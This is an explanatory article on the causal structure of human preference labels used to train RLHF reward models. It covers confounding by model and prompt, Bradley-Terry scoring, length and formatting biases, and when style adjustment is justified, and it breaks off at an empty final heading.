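# Causal graphs of how human preference labels for language model responses are generated

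## How a preference label is produced and how to read a causal graph of it

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Language model developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

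Whatever influences people's choices therefore tends to influence the language model's behaviour. Developers want some of these influences, such as a taste for correct answers, but not others. When longer responses win more often, annotators may be choosing them for their length, or they may win only because the better model happens to write longer responses. These two situations can produce the same data, but they call for different remedies. A causal graph is a diagram of the variables involved in producing the label, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. Drawing one requires an analyst to state where they think a correlation comes from.

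### One label from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents each step for a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Each record starts with a prompt, X, taken from ShareGPT or WildChat-1M, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The person who wrote the prompt was therefore not the person who later judged the responses. Two different language models from a pool of 17 then produced the responses, Y1 and Y2. M is the model that generated a given response. Each response has content, Q, which covers what it says and whether that is correct, relevant and complete. It also has style attributes, A, such as length, lists, bold type or tone.

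Three to five annotators (H) judged each pair independently. O, the order and interface, consists of the order of the responses and the form of the answer options. Here the options ran in six steps from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no midpoint, plus an option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Annotators had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

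In the next step, selection, S. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. From the rest they kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. They averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Pairs that scored zero stayed in the public release but were left out of the reward model's training data. The label, L, in the training file therefore summarises the three closest judgments of a pair that passed these filters, rather than recording one person's preference.

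Other projects carry out these steps differently. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One model, drawn at random from three, wrote both responses in a pair, once with stored facts about the participant and once without. A language model screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 in which those facts made the most difference. The research team later removed 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies ordinary chatbot users who compare answers from two models. They have little incentive to be careful, so some of their labels may be nearly random. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators started with prompts the researchers specified and then wrote their own.

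### The full graph

These differences in procedure are differences in the graph. With Y, Q and A standing for either of the two responses, the arrows are:

- X → Y and M → Y: the prompt and the generating model shape the text.
- Y → Q and Y → A: the text fixes its own content and style.
- X → Q: whether a response is correct or relevant depends on the question.
- Q → L: annotators choose the response that says better things.
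- A → L: annotators respond to how it is written.
- X → L: the prompt changes what annotators look for.
- H → L: annotators differ in knowledge, taste and care.
- O → L: position and answer options affect the choice.
- H → X: present only where annotators write their own prompts.
- X, Y, H and L → S: filters act on topics, on differences between responses, on attention checks and on the votes themselves.

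Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable does not directly affect another, which is often a stronger assumption than including the arrow. The list has no arrow from H or X to M. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* draws the generator at random, which guarantees that neither variable affects M, whereas a service that sent hard questions to a stronger model would create an arrow X → M. The same study also needs an arrow H → Y, which is not in the list, because facts about the annotator were used to produce one of the two responses.

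Published graphs are usually smaller. In the graph from *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), the prompt and each response determine an unobserved reward in the annotator's mind, and the two rewards determine L. A reward model is trained to estimate these rewards.

### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r(X, Y) and that the annotator chooses Y1 with probability

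P(Y1 chosen | X, Y1, Y2) = σ(r(X, Y1) − r(X, Y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the function r under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

If the model scores Y1 one point above Y2, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the annotator chose Y1 and 1.31 when the annotator chose Y2.

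The formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any function f of the prompt alone to every score leaves that difference unchanged, because (r(x, y1) + f(x)) − (r(x, y2) + f(x)) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). The probabilities and the loss also stay the same, so preference labels, however many are collected, can determine rewards only up to a function of the prompt.

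*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding f(x) to the reward does not change the best policy in RLHF, the usual next step. RLHF normally maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) multiplies this product by the same factor for every response to x, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

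The pairwise loss doesn't determine each prompt's baseline score, which becomes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to pick the best 30% of a whole dataset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted a baseline for each prompt from the scores of six reward models, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The raw scores evidently held some useful information about prompts, although the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this.

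The cancellation also limits what the arrow X → L can mean. A prompt that made annotators equally happier with both responses would not affect L. The prompt affects L only when it changes how much some feature of the responses counts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect such changes to be normal, and give the example of conciseness, which matters more in a summary than in creative writing.

A good fit also does not show that r measures quality. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a single score can reproduce a set of choice rates exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For example, if response a beats b by one unit of log-odds and b beats c by one, then a must beat c by two. A consistent preference for familiar formats or short answers meets this condition, so the fitted score will include it.

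### Paths, and the difference between seeing and doing

Two variables in a graph can correlate when a path connects them, and the path can follow arrows in either direction. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the rules for the three small patterns that make up paths.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called a mediator. For example, in M → A → L, a model (M) wins the preference label (L) more often because it writes longer answers (A is answer length). Comparing only answers of equal length blocks that path.

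In a fork, such as A ← M → Q, two variables share a cause. A stronger model uses more lists and makes fewer mistakes, so lists and correctness are correlated even if neither affects the other. Looking at one model at a time removes the part of the correlation that M creates.

In a collider, two variables share an effect, and conditioning on that effect, or on something it affects, opens a path that was closed. In Q → L ← A, for example, correctness and neat formatting both help a response win. Among winners, the badly formatted responses will tend to be more correct than the rest, because they won without the help of neat formatting. Filtering on S can also open a closed path.

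The path A ← M → Q → L causes most of the trouble in preference data. It is a "backdoor" path because it starts with an arrow into A. Through this path, the confounder M connects style with the label even if style has no effect on the label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every response competes against the same reference answer. A strong model uses lists in 80% of its responses and wins 70% of the time, while a weak model uses lists in 20% and wins 40% of the time. Each model supplies half the data, and within either model, lists make no difference to the win rate. Responses with lists then win 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64% of their comparisons, and responses without lists win 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%, a difference of 18 points. But if nothing else changed, adding lists to every response would give an overall win rate of 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, and so would removing every list.

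The 64% is an observed rate, P(win | A = list). The 55% is the result of an intervention, which the literature writes P(win | do(A = list)). When the analyst has recorded the confounder, the backdoor adjustment gets from one to the other, as Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, explain for texts in general:

P(win | do(A = a)) = Σ P(M = m) × P(win | A = a, M = m), summed over the models m.

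Potential outcomes express the same idea for a single judgment. L(x; y1, y2) is the choice that a given annotator would make if shown prompt x and responses y1 and y2. Each annotator has such a value for every possible pair, but the dataset contains only the values for pairs the annotator saw. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, because an effect on one individual is a contrast between two outcomes and only one of them happens.

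The same person can also judge the same pair differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Where they had first called a response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). The sample is small, but it is reason enough to treat even one annotator's choice as partly random and to estimate the average, E[L(x; y1, y2)].

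### When an observed choice rate is a causal one

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard conditions to preference data. If all three hold, the observed choice rate equals that average, though the two can also be equal when a condition fails.

Consistency requires the recorded label to be the choice the annotator would make for this prompt and pair, L = L(X; Y1, Y2). It can fail if the same pair appears in different versions that nobody records. For example, if annotators favour the response on the left, L(x; y1, y2) has no single value unless its definition includes the display order O.

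The assumption of no unobserved confounding requires L(x; y1, y2) to be independent of which prompt and pair the annotator received. Randomly assigning prompts and pairs to annotators ensures this, but it can easily fail when annotators write their own prompts. The independence must also hold among the records that the filter kept, not just among all those that the annotators produced.

Overlap, or positivity, requires every combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of occurring: 0 < P(X = x, Y1 = y1, Y2 = y2) < 1.

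The proof takes three steps. Without confounding, the average of L(x; y1, y2) over all annotators equals its average over those who saw that pair. Overlap ensures that there are such annotators. Consistency allows their recorded labels to stand in for the potential ones. Hence

E[L(x; y1, y2)] = E[L | X = x, Y1 = y1, Y2 = y2].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of this rate equal r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). The difference in reward can then be interpreted causally, though the level of the reward itself still cannot.

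Requiring overlap between exact texts is unrealistic, since almost no response of any length appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of latent features, and require overlap among combinations of those features instead. This requirement is weaker, but the set must include every feature that matters, and leaving one out biases the estimates for the others. Some combinations are also still scarce, since complete answers are seldom succinct and work-related prompts seldom get informal replies. Bulbulia distinguishes combinations that could occur but happen to be absent, which an analyst can check for in the data, from combinations that are impossible, which further sampling cannot supply.

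Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how poor overlap affects accuracy. They took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, generated labels from a known formula (one quarter truthfulness, three quarters instruction-following), and varied how strongly the two scores correlated in training. They then tested on data in which the correlation was negative. Accuracy there fell from 64.5% when the training correlation was zero to 57.8% when it was 0.9, while accuracy on data like the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The gap between the two accuracies was already 4.8 points at zero correlation, so poor overlap doesn't explain all of it, but it does explain why the gap grew to 9.8 points. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63.

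### Style is part of a text

Content and style are features of one text, so Q and A share the parent Y even when the prompt and the model are held fixed. The arrow A → L represents the effect of changing style alone, but intervening on style means rewriting the response, which can change other features too. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, although they want the effects of features inside them.

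Rewriting a text to change one attribute can change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, told a language model to flip the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, and found that it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. In one example, a reviewer called a film the worst and gave it a 2 out of kindness, and the rewrite calls it the best but still gives it a 2. *RATE* therefore rewrites the rewrite and compares the two, so that both have the typos corrected. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the score is additive. Rewriting twice still leaves the attribute itself undefined. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" and an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information are different interventions, and they may have different effects.

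"The effect of lists on the label" can refer to several quantities. *Text-Transport* (2023) separates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, from the isolated effect of the attribute alone. Lists, for example, may come with shorter sentences and more separate points. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) similarly distinguishes changing a feature as the reader perceives it from assigning a label that changes other attributes too. In preference data, telling a model to write formally is a different intervention from changing how formal the annotator finds the text. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the two have the same effect if readers perceive what the writer intended, overlap holds, and the text accounts for all the confounding.

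Someone must also decide which features of a response count as content. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026), the analyst declares which part of a text must stay fixed, and the rest may change. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an artifact as anything about the two responses that does not depend on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) replaces the *RRM* diagram with one in which the prompt contains a latent intention and the artifact is statistically independent of the prompt. A formal tone that appears mostly in responses to work-related prompts fits the *RRM* definition of an artifact but violates the later graph's independence assumption.

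Data can't always show which of these graphs is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that when artifact and quality correlate perfectly, a graph with an arrow from artifact to label and a graph without it fit equally well. Less extreme cases can also be ambiguous because, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes, observed relationships are typically compatible with many graphs. Even when an arrow is known to exist, whether a reward model should use it is a separate question, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat as a judgment for each analyst and each application. For example, the guidelines for the coding tasks in *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments to be readable. An analyst who classes comments as style might remove their influence on the label, while one who classes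 them as content would see that influence as part of what the annotators were hired to judge.

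## Style that causes the label and style that only accompanies quality

Suppose that responses with lists beat a fixed reference answer 60% of the time, and responses without lists beat it 40% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels will probably learn to score lists highly. Whether it should do so depends on why lists win more often. There are at least four possible reasons, and the same four apply to length:

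- The model route, A ← M → Q → L. This is the backdoor path: better models use more lists but win for other reasons, so the correlation is spurious.
- The content route, A ← Y → Q → L. A response that makes six points needs more words than one that makes two, and is more likely to put them in a list. Annotators reward the points. The correlation between lists and the label is still spurious, although the influence of content on the label is real and wanted.
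- The shortcut route, A → L. Annotators skim the responses and assume that a long or tidy one is more careful. This influence is real and unwanted.
- The usefulness route, A → U → L, where U is how easily a reader can use the response. Numbered steps help somebody who is assembling a shelf and keeps looking away from the screen. This influence is real and wanted.

The single arrow A → L in the full graph covers both the shortcut route and the usefulness route.

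Real datasets mix these routes. To see how they differ, suppose that only one operates at a time, every prompt asks for instructions, and the gap in win rates is always 20 points. The table shows what else one would expect, in percentage points.

| Route | Gap among responses from one model | Gain from putting a prose answer's existing points in a list | Gain from doing the same to a letter of condolence |
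|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Usefulness | 20 | 20 | 0, or a loss |

An analyst can make the same-model comparison with the original records if those records show which model wrote each response. The other comparisons require rewritten responses and new judgments.

### Breaking the correlation

One remedy is to change the training data so that style no longer correlates with quality. Suppose each model answers every prompt twice, once with a list and once in prose, making the same points, and annotators judge the results. If the model route or the content route produced the original gap, the gap disappears and the reward model does not learn to favour lists from these labels. If the shortcut route produced it, annotators still favour lists, the gap is still 20 points, and collecting more of these labels only measures the shortcut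 more precisely.

An easier remedy is to delete old records until long and short responses win equally often. This can cancel out a shortcut, but it also cancels any useful effect of length, and it does damage if length merely accompanies content. Suppose that complete responses win 80% of the time and incomplete ones 20%, whatever their length. Suppose also that 80 of 100 long responses are complete, but only 20 of 100 short ones. Long responses then win 68 times and short ones 32 times. To equalise these counts, a developer randomly deletes 36 of the long responses' wins and 36 of the short responses' losses. In the remaining records, a complete response wins about 65% of the time if it is long and 89% if it is short. A reward model trained on these records would learn to penalise length, even though the annotators didn't care about it.

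Something like this may happen in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which balancing the data by length weakened the correlation between reward and length but also lowered accuracy. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets reward models the narrower target of scoring equally correct answers without regard to length. It tests them on school mathematics problems because an answer can grow from a bare number to hundreds of words without becoming more or less correct. Even this target could rule out a wanted effect of length, since a pupil may need the longer explanation.

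### Purely spurious associations and necessary features

Veitch and colleagues formally define when an attribute only accompanies whatever causes the label. They divide a text into the part the attribute doesn't influence, the part it influences that has no effect on the label, and the part it influences that does affect the label. In one of their examples, the attribute is the sentiment of a product review and the label is the number of "helpful" votes. If books get more positive reviews and book buyers also vote more generously, sentiment and votes will correlate even though neither affects the other. But an enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which is more helpful.

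Write Y for the response and Y* for the part of it that A doesn't influence. Veitch and colleagues call the association between A and L purely spurious if

L ⊥ Y | Y*, A,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, someone who already knows the attribute and the part of the text it leaves alone learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the text.

The model route fits this definition. The content route fits it if lengthening a response means padding it, which leaves the content unchanged, but not if it means adding content, because length then affects the label through the content.

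The equation can mislead when the attribute is something like a word count. If a response consisted only of its content and its word count, those two would determine the whole response, so the equation would hold even if annotators voted on length alone. The explanation Veitch and colleagues give with the definition is safer to apply. They explain that, without the association created by a common cause or by selection, the part of the text that the attribute doesn't influence would be enough to predict the label. Neither the shortcut route nor the usefulness route meets this condition.

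Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities instead. For lists and wins, these are:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among responses that have a list and win, the share that would lose without it.
- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among responses that have no list and lose, the share that would win with one.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because changing it doesn't change the reviewer's verdict. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. The word "not" is a necessary feature, because removing it from a sentence often changes whether that sentence contradicts another, but adding it doesn't guarantee a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that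 some researchers apply the word "spurious" to every correlation between a single feature and the label, while others keep it for correlations with no direct causal explanation.

We can calculate both probabilities for the list example if adding a list never turns a win into a loss. Under the shortcut route, 60 of every 100 responses with lists win, and 40 of them would have won without the list, so PN = 20/60 = 1/3. Of every 100 responses without lists, 60 lose, and 20 of them would have won with a list, so PS is also 1/3. The usefulness route gives the same values, while the model and content routes give zero for both. PN and PS can therefore distinguish real influences from spurious correlations, but not wanted influences from unwanted ones.

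Joshi and colleagues also tested when balanced data make a model indifferent to a feature. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They balanced the labels, trained a language model only on examples with a certain feature, and tested it on examples without that feature, and vice versa. Performance barely changed when the feature was a pair of exclamation marks, but it changed a lot when the feature was high word overlap between the two sentences, even though overlap had no correlation with the label in training. Removing word overlap from the model's internal representations also lowered its accuracy substantially, while removing the exclamation marks did not.

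They conclude that a model should use necessary features, but together with the rest of the text. This is convincing for their task because a pair of sentences has a correct label, which "not" helps to determine. A preference label only records what somebody chose, so a high PN for lists might mean that annotators need the list to follow the instructions, or that lists impress them too easily.

### Does length work through information?

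If annotators reward long responses only for what they contain, the content route explains the whole correlation. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue for an account of this kind in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, though their main experiments use GPT-4 as the judge and so concern an AI's preferences. They propose that perceived quality depends on the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt).

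In one experiment, pasting the same response three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the 50% of the unaltered response. In another, GPT-4 wrote concise, ordinary and detailed responses when prompted for each. The detailed ones contained the most information and won most often, and the concise ones won least often. Human judges who compared some of these responses with the reference answers also chose the detailed ones more often (61.6% of the time) than the concise ones (10.8%).

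So GPT-4 doesn't simply count words, but it could still be using length as a shortcut. The evidence doesn't rule this out, because repeating a response three times introduces an obvious defect, and the request for detail changed content and length together. Hu and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-4 preferred a response of more than 500 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one.

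More information does not always make an answer better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies AI judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of cases, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Such a judge responds to information rather than length itself, but this preference is still partly a shortcut because the judge rewards claims without checking them.

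Length and information are just as hard to separate when the judges are human experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that practising attorneys chose the better of two legal answers 70.3% of the time. When the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to make it the longer of the two, that fell to 43.7%, but the new version may also have contained more useful analysis.

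### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask annotators to score the qualities that matter separately and compare these scores with their choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to choose between responses from 13 models without knowing which model wrote which. The clinicians also scored responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The responses they chose were longer on average.

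In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians rarely chose a response they had scored lower on safety. The chosen response scored lower than the rejected one on harmlessness in 4.0% of comparisons and on accuracy in 2.1%. But it scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% and on accuracy in 39.0%, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any safety criterion. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

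The main evidence compares whole models. The model ranked first by preference failed on harmlessness (a score of −1 or −2) in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model ranked second. But the models were not all rated on the same cases, so this gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty. The votes on individual pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the larger percentages consist mostly of ties. Two harmless responses ought to tie on harmlessness, and a clinician then has to choose between them on other grounds. Still, because of these ties, a reward model trained on the votes would learn more about those other grounds than about safety.

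The other grounds are harder to identify. Accuracy and harmlessness scores together predicted the votes with a pseudo-R² of 0.551, where 0 means that the features add nothing. A group of "surface" features, made up of length, clarity and completeness, did slightly better, at 0.588. But completeness is part of content, and clarity is a large part of what makes a response usable, so this figure combines the shortcut route with the content and usefulness routes. The groups also overlap a great deal, since all the features together reached 0.731, only 0.18 more than the accuracy and harmlessness scores alone. Shortcuts might account for some of that 0.18, but the regression can't show how much because it groups length with clarity and completeness.

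### Stated priorities and the weight on length

People can also say directly what they want from a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such statements with ratings in the public dataset PRISM. The 1,396 PRISM participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then scored responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. These attributes did not include length.

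Length nevertheless had the strongest association with the scores of any feature measured. Among responses to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the model, the display position and other features of the text. Longer responses also scored higher when both came from the same model, though by a smaller margin (1.84 points), so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI judges of medical answers, again after accounting for which model wrote the answers.

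Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much they rewarded length, but their relative priorities did not. Participants could write comments after each conversation. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. They detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%, though their method missed most requests of either kind.

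Some people explicitly ask for longer answers, which is evidence against treating the whole effect of length as a shortcut taken by careless readers. But a request for "more detail" is at least as much about content as length, so it doesn't show that anyone wants more words for their own sake.

The study also contains a hint of the shortcut. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names in a response was barely associated with that impression. The longer responses may have contained more facts in total, or may only have seemed to. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of the facts to tell which.

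### Who may call a taste a bias

Even a perfect estimate of how much annotators favour length would not show whether they are wrong to favour it. Developers who want to correct for style are claiming to know better than the annotators how much style should count.

The best argument for correcting annotators is that they sometimes fail by their own standards. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the dispute, makes this argument against LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public website where volunteers vote between two anonymous responses. It says voters skim for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis, and it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it examined. That figure may partly reflect its own tastes, but some of the votes are hard to defend. In one, the winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a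 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. Anyone who asks about cake pans presumably wants to know which is bigger, so a developer can call this vote a mistake without replacing the voter's values with its own.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies a similar standard to models trained on preferences. It counts favouring length as a bias when the extra words add no substance, and favouring lists as a bias when prose would suit the question better. This is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about what suits the question, and readers may disagree.

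The best argument for deferring to annotators is that presentation is part of what people value in writing, and readers know more about this value than developers do. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that style is central to what RLHF contributes and that critics were wrong to dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer". Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* gives the example of retellings that become bestsellers, and argues that making a model more fun to use provides value. The Decoder reported that LMArena defended its rankings as reflecting "millions of fresh, real human preferences", though LMArena was responding to a different criticism, about how companies test models on the site. Letting developers decide is also risky, because if they can call any inconvenient preference a bias, the reward model may end up reflecting their taste while still being presented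 as based on human feedback.

LMArena's own approach is to publish rankings with and without an adjustment for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. If z is the vector of these differences, then

P(left response wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ · z),

where each β is a model's strength and γ holds the weights on style. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues describe the style features as possible confounders but concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

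In the causal graph, though, a style that voters respond to is a mediator (M → A → L). Adjusting for it changes the question from which model people prefer to which model they would prefer if all models wrote in the same style. Both questions are legitimate, and a developer choosing a model for a chat product may care more about the unadjusted one. The adjustment can also remove credit for substance, because length and quality may share causes. For example, Li and colleagues note that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

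In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar site run by the French government and say that the influence of style is difficult to separate from genuine preference. They attribute many such effects to ordinary tendencies in human judgment rather than to annotation errors. But even an ordinary tendency can lead people to choose responses they would reject if they knew more. A developer could test this by showing voters the sizes of the two cake pans and letting them vote again. If most of them switched, the developer would be respecting their preferences by correcting the original votes. If they still chose the longer or better-formatted response after checking the facts, the developer would need some other reason to overrule them, such as the safety of a patient who has to rely on the answer.

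## The prompt as a common cause of response style and label

Length and approval can also be correlated because of the prompt. Coding questions tend to get code blocks, work-related questions a formal tone, and difficult questions long answers. The same properties of the prompt also affect the rating. For example, models make more mistakes on difficult questions, and the people who ask them may be harder to please. The prompt is therefore a confounder, and the backdoor path is A ← Y ← X → Q → L.

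The problem is easiest to see when people rate one response at a time, for instance with a thumbs up or down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that easy prompts get short answers 80% of the time and approval 90% of the time. Hard prompts get long answers 80% of the time and approval 50% of the time. For a given kind of prompt, length makes no difference to approval. If there are equally many easy and hard prompts, 80 of every 100 long answers respond to hard prompts and 20 to easy ones, and for short answers it is the other way round. The approval rates are then:

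- Long answers: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%
- Short answers: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%

Approval would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% whether every answer were long or every answer were short. An analyst who ignored the prompts would wrongly conclude that people dislike long answers. Comparing answers to equally difficult prompts removes the 24-point gap in approval between long and short answers. Training a reward model to be invariant to length can require the same adjustment for prompt difficulty.

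### What cancels within a pair

Preference labels avoid this particular problem because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt has a 90% chance of approval and every answer to a hard prompt has a 50% chance. If an answer's score is its log-odds of approval, these answers score 2.2 and 0. A long and a short answer to an easy prompt then differ by 2.2 − 2.2 = 0, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each wins half the time. It predicts the same for a hard prompt. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out in *What Wins a Vote?* that topic alone cannot predict which side wins when both models answer the same question.

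The protection disappears if a developer builds pairs from single ratings of answers to different prompts. Suppose the developer draws one long and one short answer at random from the example above and keeps the pair if people approved of exactly one. Only the long answer is approved in 0.58 × 0.18 = 10.4% of draws, and only the short one in 0.82 × 0.42 = 34.4%. The long answer therefore wins only 23% of the kept pairs, although length has no effect.

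Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt's effect only if that effect adds the same amount to both scores. If different models wrote the responses, the prompt may affect them differently. Suppose a strong and a weak model do equally well on easy prompts, where each writes the longer answer half the time and wins half the time. On hard prompts, the strong model writes the longer answer 90% of the time and wins 90% of the time. Within each kind of prompt, length has no effect on which answer wins. With equally many prompts of each kind, the strong model wins 76% of the comparisons in which its answer is longer and 57% of those in which it is shorter. Even to an analyst who knows which model wrote which answer, length appears to raise the strong model's win rate by 19 percentage points, because its longer answers come disproportionately from hard prompts. Only adjusting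 for both the model and the prompt's difficulty removes the difference.

The prompt's influence on both style and label matters for rankings that adjust for style. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate how formatting relates to votes on compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, while estimating a separate strength for each model. They acknowledge that these controls don't account for differences in difficulty and task type.

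### Prompts that change what length is worth

A prompt can also change how much annotators care about length. If a is a response's length, q is its quality and w(x) is the value of length for prompt x, a simple reward is

r(x, y) = f(x) + w(x) · a + q.

Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes f(x) but leaves w(x) · (a1 − a2). Because w(x) varies with the prompt, one fixed weight on length will be wrong for some prompts.

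Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example in which the best level of conciseness depends on the task. The reward is β0(z − γ0)² for summaries and β1(z − γ1)² for creative writing, where z is how concise the response is. If β0 and β1 are negative, the reward peaks at z = γ0 for summaries and at z = γ1 for creative writing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect γ0 to be higher because a summary should be more concise.

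To put numbers on this, measure conciseness from 0 to 10, set both β's to −0.1, and let the best value be 8 for a summary and 4 for a story. Compare a response at 7 with one at 3:

| Task | Score at 7 | Score at 3 | Chance that the more concise response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −0.1 | −2.5 | 92% |
| Story | −0.9 | −0.1 | 31% |

The more concise response wins 61% of the time overall if half the prompts ask for summaries, but only 43% if a fifth do. A reward model that learned a single effect of conciseness across all prompts would therefore score concise responses higher if trained on the first dataset and lower if trained on the second, even though the annotators' preferences were identical.

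Real preferences about response style do seem to vary with the prompt. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which describes prompts with numerical scores, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, and this rises to 66% when one of the prompt's scores is a standard deviation higher. The value of tables, however, depends far more on the user than on the prompt. In the PRISM ratings, Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. It was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, where relevance to the prompt counted for less.

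Averages can hide such differences. Across all the compar:IA votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, responses with one standard deviation more code blocks had 0.8% higher odds of winning, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the odds were 13.1% higher on coding prompts and 6.1% lower on writing prompts. These figures are exploratory, because the prompts were sorted into tasks by keyword rules that nobody had validated on this dataset, and about a third of the prompts ended up in "other". The differences are plausible for coding and writing, but the largest figure for code blocks, 23.2% higher odds, was for translation, where the reason is less obvious.

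Removing the influence of length for all prompts will do harm on those where length is valuable. Balancing the training data by length has this drawback, and *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports it for reward models that use two outputs to separate length from quality.

### Prompts that change what length accompanies

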